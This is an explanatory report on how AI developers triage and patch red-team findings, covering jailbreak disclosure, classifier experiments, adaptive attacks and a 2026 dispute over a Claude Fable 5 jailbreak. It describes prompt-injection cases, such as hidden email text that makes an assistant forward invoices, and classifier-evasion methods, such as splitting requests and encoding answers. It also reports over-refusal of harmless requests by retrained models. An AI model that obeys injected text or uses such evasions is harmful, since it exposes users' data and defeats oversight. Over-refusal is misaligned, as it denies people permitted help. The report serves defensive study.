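# How AI developers respond to red-team findings: prioritisation, quick patches and lasting fixes

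## How a red-team finding becomes a fix

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its failures before malicious users do. The method began in the military, where one group played the enemy to test a plan, and later spread to computer security. AI companies took it up widely after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and a US executive order of October 2023 defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues draw on 26 interviews and visits to three public events to describe most exercises with generative AI as four steps: gather critical thinkers, give them access, have them provoke bad behaviour, then analyse the evidence to reduce that behaviour and test later models. In that last step, security staff judge the evidence, engineers change the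 product, managers weigh the cost, and somebody decides what the person who found the failure may say about it in public.

Suppose a school puts a chatbot online that explains lessons but refuses to write pupils' essays. The people who build and defend it are the blue team. The school asks three teachers to try to make it break its rules, and these teachers are the red team (a program that sends thousands of test questions could be one too). One teacher asks the chatbot to play a famous novelist reading her old school essay aloud, and it writes a full essay. That trick is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The teacher's report of the jailbreak, with the prompt, the essay and the date as evidence, is a finding.

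Safeguards can be built into the model or added around it. *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026) quotes examples of both from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC): training a model to refuse, which changes the model itself, and classifiers, which are external tools. A safety classifier is a separate, smaller model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The school's version would block finished essays. Blocking a sample paragraph that a teacher had asked for would be a false positive.

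Prompt injection works through instructions in material that the system reads, so it doesn't require the user to trick the system. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides text in his CV instructing the model to approve him for interview, and the model approves him.

### Why a model failure is not an ordinary bug

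The CV trick resembles SQL injection, an old problem in web security. SQL is a language for querying databases, and in an injection attack a visitor types an SQL command into a form field meant for a name, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which keeps the command and the name separate so that the database never runs the name as a command. David C, a technical director at the NCSC, argued in December 2025 that language models can't be protected in the same way. The recruiter's instructions and the candidate's CV reach the model as one run of text, and the model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). He concluded that prompt injection may never have a full fix.

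Programmers write ordinary software rule by rule, whereas a model's behaviour comes from its training data, so developers cannot find the flaw in a particular line of code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that this difference often makes a model's weaknesses harder to pinpoint, though they can be easy to exploit.

An attack may also work once and fail minutes later, because chatbots normally choose each token partly at random. The organisers of a red-teaming event at the hacker conference DEF CON 32 encountered this problem, according to the blog post *We Need to Integrate and Unify for AI Security*. They paid for reports that documented one kind of failure with a whole dataset, and they measured failure against the developer's own description of the model's purpose.

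A repair can also damage other behaviour. The same parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) produce every answer, so training that stops the homework helper from reciting novelists' essays may also make it reluctant to discuss novelists. Patches to ordinary software can break things too, but a programmer can usually find out which parts of the program depend on the line she changed, whereas nobody can list which of a language model's behaviours depend on the parameters that training changed.

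### One finding, six steps

In an invented example, a company sells an email assistant that sends each customer a summary of the night's mail at 7 a.m. Ines, an outside red teamer, uses white text to hide an instruction at the bottom of a newsletter. The instruction is to forward the reader's latest invoice to an outside address. The assistant does so in 7 of 20 trials on her own test accounts.

The report comes first, and Ines alone decides whether to make it. She needs a channel that accepts such reports, which many companies do not offer, and she takes a legal risk. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) points out that probing for harmful outputs breaks developers' usage policies, and the legal protections for security researchers may not cover it. What she writes affects how fast the company can act. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026),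 in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. Developers told them that a useful report names the model, its version, the finder's location and the access channel, since people may reach the same model through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text. But each extra question gives a finder another reason to give up, and the forms ranged from 7 fields to 53.

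A security engineer at the company then tries to make the failure happen again, a step called reproduction. This begins triage, the work of deciding whether a finding is valid, how serious it is and how soon to act. Whether the engineer sees the failure depends a good deal on chance. If the attack works 35 per cent of the time, an engineer who tries it three times has a 27 per cent chance (0.65³) of seeing nothing. If it works 5 per cent of the time, that chance rises to 86 per cent, although an attacker who mailed the newsletter to 10,000 customers would still collect about 500 invoices. In 2024 Microsoft required entrants to its Copilot bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders for valid findings) to supply clear steps that reproduced the failure on the latest, fully patched version.

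Companies also reject findings for reasons that have little to do with whether the attack works. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined the policies of 264 companies and counted the grounds for exclusion. Lack of demonstrable impact came up eight times, expected model behaviour seven, lack of reproducibility five and low risk four. Two exclusions covered problems that cannot be patched, a ground that would make little sense for most software. The engineer handling Ines's report may see it in the press if he wrongly closes it, but accepting weak reports takes up his colleagues' time.

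The severity rating estimates how much harm a finding could lead to and determines its place in the queue. In its guidelines for AI systems, Microsoft rates prompt injection Critical if an attacker can extract another user's data, or take privileged actions in her name, without her doing anything. If she has to click on something first, the rating drops to Important. Ines's attack runs while the customer is asleep, so it is Critical on that scale. If the customer had to press a "summarise" button first, it would be Important. Microsoft says it always prioritises fixing Critical and Important issues in its online services. It treats harmful content more crudely. The AI guidelines class a chatbot's hate speech only as in or out of scope for investigation, with no severity rating.

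Ordinary software security has a shared standard, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), for scoring vulnerabilities from 0 to 10 based on properties such as whether an attacker needs a login. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE) gives each publicly known vulnerability its own number, so people can be sure they are discussing the same one.

Developers mostly rate the severity of AI jailbreaks by their own rules, although several companies have begun work on a common scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The rating can affect payment, since the 2024 Copilot terms paid only for findings rated Critical or Important. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to give low ratings, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Both men report findings to developers and are parties to this dispute. Still, the incentive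 they describe comes from developers rating findings about their own models, and does not require bad faith.

The manager responsible for the product typically now has to choose a fix, on the engineers' advice. A narrow block leaves invoices exposed to the next variant of the attack, but a broad one may stop the assistant from doing any forwarding, which is what customers bought it for. A quick patch is a fast, narrow change that blocks the reported failure without removing its cause. It at least gives the engineers time to work on a lasting fix. Remediation is the whole process, from that first block to a lasting change that has passed testing.

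In a retest, Ines or another red team attacks the system again after the fix. A good retest includes reworded versions of her sentence, as well as ordinary newsletters to count false positives. Twenty clean runs prove little, because an attack that still worked 14 per cent of the time would produce twenty clean runs in about one test out of twenty. Ruling out a 1 per cent success rate with the same confidence takes about 300 clean runs. The engineering lead who decides when to stop testing also has a schedule to keep, and a failed retest means more work on the fix.

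Disclosure comes last, and Ines has to deal with the company's lawyers and press office. Under coordinated disclosure, she tells the developer first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. If she has signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), the company may be able to keep her silent for good, and she loses public credit for the work. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) cites reputational risk as a strong incentive for organisations to keep red-team results to themselves. That silence may leave other developers exposed, since the same hidden sentence might work on their assistants. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors.

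### Fixes, from the fastest to the slowest

How long a fix takes depends on the company and the product, and can only be estimated roughly from the work involved. Blocking a term is the fastest fix. An engineer adds the phrase "forward the latest invoice" to a filter, and within hours the assistant skips any email that contains it. The filter stops only that wording, and David C warns against such lists because an attacker has endless ways to rephrase. It also blocks legitimate emails, such as one from an accountant who writes "please forward the latest invoice".

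Changing the system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer places ahead of every conversation, takes hours or a few days, most of it spent testing. The company could add a line telling the assistant to treat the text of emails as information, never as a command. The line would apply however an attacker worded the email. But it is only another instruction, and the model that has just followed Ines's may not follow this one. The line may also make the assistant ignore instructions that the customer wants it to follow, such as when the customer forwards a colleague's email and asks the assistant to do what the colleague says.

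Retraining a classifier probably takes days to weeks. Engineers collect examples of the attack and harmless emails that look similar, train the classifier to tell them apart, and put it in front of the assistant, whose own model doesn't change. A classifier can catch paraphrases that a list of phrases would miss, but it also produces false positives and adds some computing for every message. Researchers have measured how far a classifier generalises from a few examples, and developers disagree about how much this helps. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. These claims are compatible if Google means general resistance to jailbreaks, which is much harder to build than a block on a class that somebody has already reported.

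Training the model further likely takes weeks or more. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one such fix, to an agent that operates a web browser for its user. OpenAI trained a second model to attack the agent, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The attacking model drafts an injection, a simulator plays out how the agent would react, and the attacking model revises its draft based on the result. In one attack, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but an email planted in the user's inbox led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI then trained the agent on attacks that had succeeded against it and released the new version to all Atlas users, with stronger safeguards around the model.

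This kind of training can protect against a whole family of attacks in every product that uses the new version of the model. It can also affect any other behaviour, because it changes the parameters the model uses for every answer. OpenAI did not say how long the fix took or how often the attacks succeeded before and after it, so outsiders cannot tell how well it worked. The company doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection.

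Changing a product's design takes weeks or months, because it affects permissions, screens and customers' habits. The aim is to limit the harm when an attacker deceives the model, as will sometimes happen. Fortune (2025) reported two such features in Atlas: a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without the user's account credentials, and a "Watch Mode" that helps the user stay in control on sensitive sites. Atlas also asks for confirmation before certain steps, such as a purchase, which helps if the user reads the request. David C puts most weight on such limits, provided that ordinary code enforces them without relying on the model's judgement. He passes on a rule: while a model is processing text from some person, it should have no more privileges than that person has. Under that rule, the assistant could not forward an invoice while reading Ines's newsletter, whatever she had written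 in it.

Design fixes make AI systems less useful. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, reported that the person who proposed one such fix conceded it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

Switching the assistant off may take minutes, but withdrawal is still one of the slowest responses because a company is likely to put that decision off longest. Withdrawal stops the attack, but it also removes everything useful that the assistant did. If the developer has let the public download the model's files, those copies stay in use.

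A company can make these fixes one after another. In Ines's case, it might block her phrase the same day, retrain a classifier over the next fortnight, and remove the assistant's ability to send mail unprompted in the next version, retesting after each change. The danger is that once the first block stops her original email, somebody marks the finding as closed and the pressure to do the slower work disappears.

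### What developers publish about repairs

Nobody outside the companies can say how often that happens, because developers publish few figures on how long they take to fix findings or how many they leave unfixed. Piao and colleagues found that 65 per cent of the policies that mention AI include a commitment on timing, compared with 31 per cent of the others. The commitments they read ranged from a reply within 90 days to a reply "as soon as possible", but a reply does not guarantee a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish the time to fix for each model, along with the number and severity of its jailbreaks.

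Without such figures, most of the evidence comes from individual cases: repairs that companies chose to describe, disputes that became public, and experiments that outsiders could run themselves. Findings that companies quietly fixed or ignored rarely become public, and nobody knows how many there are.

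## How well quick patches work: experiments with safety classifiers

Most published experiments on quick patches concern safety classifiers. Engineers can test a new classifier on stored attacks before any customer meets it.

### From one jailbreak to a patch

The teacher who got an essay out of the school's homework helper by asking it to play a novelist reading aloud reported a single prompt. A classifier trained on that prompt alone might learn only to block the novelist's name, so the engineers need many more examples. They give the prompt to a language model and ask it to describe the trick, then to write new prompts that use the same trick for other forbidden requests. In one, a retired professor dictates his old lab report, and in another, a grandmother recites her prize-winning book review. The engineers then train the classifier on these and on harmless prompts, such as a pupil's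 question about the novelist's life.

The classifier then gives each request a score, say from 0 to 1, for how likely it is to be an attack. The engineers choose a threshold, the score above which the system blocks the request. A threshold of 0.5 may block nearly every essay trick but also many innocent questions about novelists, while a threshold of 0.9 may let through the innocent questions and some of the tricks. Engineers often decide how many false positives they can tolerate, then choose the threshold that catches the most attacks within that limit. They then test the system on prompts not used in training, and measure how many attacks still succeed and how many harmless requests it blocks.

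*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full statement of this method. Attackers had publicly broken even some of the best defences within hours of release, so the researchers proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each whole class after seeing a few examples, rather than wait for an unbreakable model.

The researchers tested six known kinds of jailbreak, including requests written in cipher and conversations that escalate turn by turn. For each kind, they held back a variant that the classifier never saw in training, such as one using a different code. A language model wrote 1,000 imitations of each kind, which the researchers used to retrain a classifier that guarded three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. After one observed example of each kind, retraining cut attack success by 99.6 per cent on the familiar versions and 93.6 per cent on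 the unseen variants. Much of the improvement came from the imitations. When the researchers retrained on the original examples alone, 12 per cent of attacks across both test sets still succeeded, compared with about 1.3 per cent when they used all 1,000 imitations of each kind.

Peng and colleagues also tried a simpler patch, in which a language model wrote text patterns for a filter to block. The filter did well on the familiar attacks, but its effectiveness dropped much more on the unseen variants than the retrained classifier's did. This is roughly what one would expect, because the filter blocks only text that matches its patterns.

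The researchers set the retrained classifier's threshold so that it would block about as much as the old one, and refusals rose only slightly on WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. They caution that part of this result may come from familiarity with WildChat, because the retraining used harmless requests from that collection, which the original classifier had probably never seen. A developer whose customers write differently could see more false positives.

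The experiment also assumed that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which in practice depends on monitoring or on somebody like Ines sending a report. The researchers chose the unseen variants in advance, so nobody studied the patched classifier and tried to get round it. They concede that attackers who know how the patching works may design attacks to counter it. They also limit the claim to harms that take sustained use of a jailbroken model, because a patch comes too late if one answer is enough to cause a disaster.

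### A second test, on real attackers' prompts

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, repeated the experiment on about 16,000 prompts from people who had attacked its own classifiers. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes splitting the prompts by date, training on imitations of the earlier half and testing on the later half. Attack success fell from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent. Splitting by date is a fairer test than inventing variants, because developers in practice know past attacks but not future ones. Even so, the people who wrote the later prompts were attacking the old classifier, and might have done better against the new one if they could have probed it.

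Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours. Putting it into production could add days. Anthropic's plan allows 1 to 10 days for adjusting a classifier, and weeks to months if an attack requires a new kind of defence. Most of the delay in a quick patch therefore comes from triage, testing and release rather than training.

The company expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks (single jailbreaks that work on most harmful requests in a whole domain) to be available on 10–20% of days or fewer. Whether that forecast holds depends heavily on how quickly the company fixes each one. If a fix takes ten days, such jailbreaks can appear no more than once every 50 to 100 days, whereas with one-day fixes they can appear every 5 to 10 days. These figures assume that the company learns of each jailbreak as soon as it becomes public.

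The patch raised the false-positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent, probably because the new classifier blocked more general biology. Anthropic thought that adding harmless biology to the training data would likely lower that rate.

### What small percentages come to

Repeated attempts can defeat a classifier that stops 99 per cent of attacks. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent. On the same assumption of independence, Anthropic's patch raised the number of attempts an attacker needs for an even chance of success from 6 to 131. The extra attempts are a real obstacle to somebody typing prompts by hand, but a script can make them with little effort.

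Real attempts are not independent. An attacker learns from each refusal, so her fiftieth attempt should be better than her first, while repeating the same blocked prompt a hundred times would help her very little. Once a jailbreak works, other people can copy it, and their success rate may be close to 100 per cent until the developer patches it. The developer can also suspend an account after its tenth blocked request, which ends the series early. And an average success rate of 1 per cent may combine a few skilled people who succeed often with a large majority who never do. The 63 per cent figure illustrates how fast small chances add up, but it does not predict any particular attacker's chance of success.

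False positives add up in the same way. If their rate rises from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent on a million harmless requests, the system blocks 4,000 of them instead of 1,000. If ten dangerous requests arrived with that million and the classifier caught them all, 4,000 of its 4,010 blocks would still be of harmless requests. False positives also affect some users more than others. The classifier may block a toxicology student every week but will hardly ever block someone who wants a birthday poem.

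### Hundreds of attackers with prizes to win

Human attackers, unlike stored prompts, can adapt to a defence. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited attackers to break a system that Anthropic had built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its designers began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not discuss. For example, the model may discuss high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model turned the list into training examples and disguised many of them with known jailbreak techniques, so the classifiers were trained on a wide range of attacks before anyone outside had reported one. One classifier checked the user's request, and another checked the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it midway.

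Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part over two months. They could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. The researchers' central estimate of the time participants spent was 4,720 hours, based on usage logs and participants' own estimates, and the headline figure of over 3,000 hours is the low end of their range. None of the 113 reports showed a jailbreak that got all ten questions answered with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The programme paid about $95,000, nearly all of it for partial successes.

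The researchers traced one apparent universal jailbreak to a mistake in the software around the classifier. The classifier had caught the harmful answer, but the software let up to 128 more tokens reach the user. Retraining the classifier would not have fixed this, and an engineer who treated the report as another jailbreak might have spent a week on the wrong component.

The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. An improved version, with a constitution about chemical weapons only, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7 per cent to computing costs. It blocked over 95 per cent of a large set of machine-made jailbreaks, compared with 14 per cent for the model alone. The increase in refusals amounted to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and Anthropic said it was not statistically significant. More importantly,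 the red teamers spent their thousands of hours attacking the prototype, which nobody could have sold, and never attacked the improved version in that study.

A public challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025 tested a system closer to the finished product, using eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 exchanges with the system. It held out for five days, but on the sixth and seventh, four of the 339 people who had passed the first question got through all eight. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four winners $55,000 in total. It later estimated that each had needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. The version that Anthropic prepared for release still differed from the challenge system, with a lower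 target for false positives and smaller classifiers.

Two features of the challenge made the attackers' work easier. An automatic grader told them whether an answer contained enough detail, which a real weapon-maker could learn only by trying the recipe. Anthropic also did not update the classifiers during the week, although in normal operation it could have done so as attacks came in. The challenge therefore measured how long unchanged classifiers could resist skilled people with feedback and a prize to win, but not how fast Anthropic would have repaired them.

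Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI security, was disappointed that only a universal jailbreak counted as success, because he thought a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would also expose worrying gaps. Anthropic reasons that a novice needs dozens of reliable answers over weeks or months to build a weapon, and would be stuck if the model refused half of them. This argument is weaker for a trained chemist who lacks only one step than for a novice who needs everything, and in nine of the reports from the first programme, the model had answered more than six of the ten questions at half the usual detail. The definition came up again in June 2026, when Anthropic called the jailbreak that had triggered a US government response "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" (Willison, 2026).

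### When retraining is not enough

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that Anthropic found by continuing to attack its classifiers. Attackers could scatter pieces of a harmful request through harmless text, or have the model disguise its answer in innocent-sounding words. The classifier that checked answers did not receive the request, so a coded answer could look like a cookery tip. More training examples could teach it to recognise particular codes, but it would still be checking answers without the requests that prompted them.

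The researchers changed the design so that a single classifier reads the request and the answer together. This took more computing power, so they put a check that needs less in front of it. In the final version, this check is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the numbers the guarded model already computes as it writes. The probe passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the larger classifier.

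Red teamers attacked the old design and each stage of the new one. The researchers called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Classifier cost (old design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
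| Old design, separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for request and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap check first, then a larger classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The reduction in extra computing is the firmest result. Anthropic says the final version adds roughly 1 per cent, compared with 23.7 per cent for the first generation. The evidence for improved security rests on very few vulnerabilities. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but about 12 per cent of the time they would turn up one or none by chance. The later rounds also used different questions and prizes.

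Anthropic describes the new system's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent as an 87 per cent drop from the original system's 0.38 per cent. But the old design refused only 0.073 per cent of traffic after the researchers tuned it to refuse less, so the new design can account for only a small part of that drop.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak of the final version in 1,736 hours of attacks. Bounty participants found none in the previous version either, but according to a footnote, expert red teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A developer that relied on the bounty alone would have thought the earlier version was safe.

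### Microsoft's rounds of attack and retraining

Microsoft had already applied the same idea to the model itself. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes a "break-fix" cycle for the company's small Phi-3 language models. Engineers collected training examples, retrained the model and used standard tests to choose a candidate for a Microsoft red team that worked independently of them. The red team's findings became training examples for the next round. After several rounds, the share of harmful answers to the red team's prompts had fallen by an average of 75 per cent. The engineers reported that repeated rounds dealt with many more risks than a single round of training typically could. However, the red team's findings had shaped the training data, so the improvement on its prompts is weak evidence of how the models would cope with a new attack.

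The retrained models also refused harmless requests. On XSTest, a public test that includes 250 harmless questions, many of which sound dangerous, Phi-3-small refused 96.5 per cent of the harmful prompts and 26.4 per cent of the harmless ones, while Phi-3-medium refused 79.0 and 12.4 per cent. Microsoft describes this as a familiar trade-off, but its own table shows that the share of harmless prompts refused can vary a lot between models. Meta's Llama 3 refused 81.5 per cent of the harmful prompts, slightly more than Phi-3-medium, and only 2.4 per cent of the harmless ones.

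Phi-3.5-MoE, a later model in the family, resisted common jailbreaks in the four languages the red team tried, but role-play over several turns still worked against it in all four.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's red team, covering over 100 products. It explains that the red team's job is only to identify risks, while each product's own team has the resources to develop the fixes. This keeps the testers independent, but the people responsible for the fixes also have to ship the product.

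The last of the team's eight lessons is that "the work of securing AI systems will never be complete", and several of their cases show how a patch in one place can miss the same weakness in another. One model that accepted both text and images usually refused to help with illegal acts when asked in text, but often complied when the red team wrote the request on an image. Other attacks chained several weaknesses across a product, so a classifier on the model would have checked only part of the attack. Larger models can often read encoded text that smaller ones cannot, so an upgrade may open a route that nobody needed to block before, and an old retest is weak evidence about the new model.

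### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attacker studies a defence and designs an attack to beat it. Neither *Rapid Response* nor Anthropic's test on stored prompts included one. But *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) used adaptive attacks against eight defences meant to protect AI agents from hidden instructions, and broke all eight. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reported that stronger adaptive attacks also got past defences against jailbreaks.

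A defence that an adaptive attacker can beat may still stop thousands of people who copy old jailbreaks from the internet. But its success rate against old attacks is a poor guide to how well it will stop skilled attackers, so the 15-fold reduction on unseen variants in *Rapid Response* is best treated as an upper estimate of the reduction against determined attackers.

Xander Davies, who works on red teaming at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes the confusion that such evidence causes in his talk *State of Jailbreaks*. He observes that breaking models looks very easy on social media but very hard in some company papers. Part of the difference is probably in what counts as a break. A screenshot needs only one bad answer, perhaps from a model with no classifier, whereas Anthropic's programmes required detailed answers to eight or ten questions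 on the most heavily guarded topics.

AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published on 17 February 2026, reported that an automated attack had produced universal jailbreaks against both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the classifier that screens requests to OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met its bounty programme's standard for a universal jailbreak. However, the attack took AISI months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. OpenAI had also exempted the accounts used in its tests from bans. An ordinary account would probably have lost access after repeated blocks.

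AISI doubts that better classifiers alone would stop the attack, because a classifier that judges one exchange at a time cannot tell a first attempt from the latest of many thousands. It recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many exchanges, which can reveal that an attacker's attempts are connected. The 63 per cent calculation leaves out that connection. AISI told both companies before it published. Each built mitigations against this particular attack, and AISI is still testing them with the companies.

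## Claude Fable 5: a disputed jailbreak, a suspension and a new classifier

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers of this kind on 9 June 2026. Three days later, after Amazon researchers reported a way round the safeguards, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw the model from all customers. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic maintained throughout that the finding was minor, while officials treated it as a matter of national security.

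### The safety margin

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled human experts. A user who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would therefore have something close to Mythos 5. In the month before the release, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on those safeguards.

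Anthropic later published the four categories of request that it trains the classifiers to tell apart. Prohibited uses include writing ransomware. High-risk dual uses are things both attackers and professional testers do, such as writing code that exploits a vulnerability. Low-risk dual uses include finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find, and benign uses include debugging. Anthropic aims to block everything in the prohibited and high-risk categories. It also deliberately blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests, and some benign ones get blocked with them.

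Anthropic calls this extra blocking the safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Suppose a hospital programmer asks Fable 5 to look for weak points in a login page she has just written. She is almost certainly honest, and many other models could help her, but the classifier may block her request because Anthropic set it to pass only requests that look very clearly safe. The system then hands her request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Anthropic expected complaints about the larger margin and accepted them so that it could offer Fable 5's other abilities to everyone.

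The margin also affects how Anthropic judges a jailbreak. If an attacker disguises the hospital programmer's request and gets an answer, Anthropic counts this as a minor jailbreak, because it blocks such requests only out of caution. It treats narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour, as more serious, and universal jailbreaks as the most serious. At the end of June, Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far as minor. But Anthropic itself decides which requests fall within the margin and which are dangerous.

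### A public claim that Anthropic rejected

The first dispute began shortly after the release, when Pliny the Liberator, a hacker known for breaking AI models, announced on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5 with prompting methods that involved several AI agents. They posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives, along with what they said was the model's system prompt.

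In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, an Anthropic spokesperson responded that a true jailbreak has to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. The spokesperson said that Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused in conversation, a technique that works on nearly all language models, and that the classifiers keep working when the model's own refusals fail. The company also said that some of the posted answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained general information from public sources. SecurityWeek did not report any outside check of these statements.

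If Anthropic is right about the answers, Pliny's finding was of little use to an attacker, but it still fits Anthropic's own definition of a jailbreak. In a post of 30 June, the company defined jailbreaks as "techniques that bypass a model's safeguards" and listed training the model to decline dangerous requests among its safeguards. Anyone who talks Fable 5 out of a refusal has therefore bypassed one safeguard, even if the classifiers would have stopped anything worse. "A jailbreak with no serious consequences" would have been a more accurate reply than "not a jailbreak". The wording matters to finders because a company can close a report it considers invalid, whereas a valid report with a low rating at least stays in the queue.

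The leaked system prompt is easier to deal with. Anthropic publishes its system prompts and does not regard their extraction as a cybersecurity risk.

### Amazon's report and the order of 12 June

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers. The fullest account of the next 24 hours is Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, which relies largely on unnamed sources. Those sources said the report showed how the researchers had jailbroken Claude Fable 5 and gained access to capabilities that threatened national security. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

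The method seems to have been simple. Anthropic says the researchers used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* says the prompt was reportedly "fix this code".

Jacobs reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* that Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and could invest another $20 billion. Amazon also offers Anthropic's models through its cloud service and is a Glasswing partner. It therefore loses money when Fable 5 goes offline, which makes its report harder to dismiss as an attack on a competitor. An Amazon spokesperson gave Axios only a general explanation, saying that governments often ask large cloud providers for advice about security risks and that Amazon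 does not share the details. That suggests the government asked first, whereas Axios's sources say Amazon initiated the contact. Axios did not report whether Amazon had told Anthropic before telling the government, as coordinated disclosure would require.

Accounts differ on what Anthropic refused to do on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying unsuccessfully to get the company to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", without providing further details. Both accounts could be true, since the official may have been describing the morning's talks and the Anthropic source the ultimatum that followed. But they give very different impressions of how much Anthropic knew when it declined. A third source, familiar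 with the government's thinking, said the order would never have come if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access" instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

CNAS, a Washington think tank, broadly follows the government's version. In its *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), Ben Hayum writes that the order came when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, wrote publicly that the administration hoped Anthropic "remediates the safety issue" and that Fable would then return to general release. Windows Report quotes his post in *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*.

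Anthropic could not have fixed the problem properly in 90 minutes. Its earlier classifier patch took about two hours to build and evaluate, not counting the release, and its engineers would have needed Amazon's prompts before they could start. If the Anthropic source described the deadline correctly, withdrawal was the only response the company could have completed in time.

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It placed both models under export controls, government rules meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers, and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using them inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, and Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m. CNAS describes the letter as the first use of export-control powers to restrict an AI model.

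Export controls were poorly suited to the problem because an American criminal could have used Amazon's technique as easily as a foreign one. The order stopped Americans only because Anthropic could not tell them from foreign users. Officials reportedly chose export controls as the fastest way to limit misuse while Anthropic worked on a fix.

### How serious was the finding?

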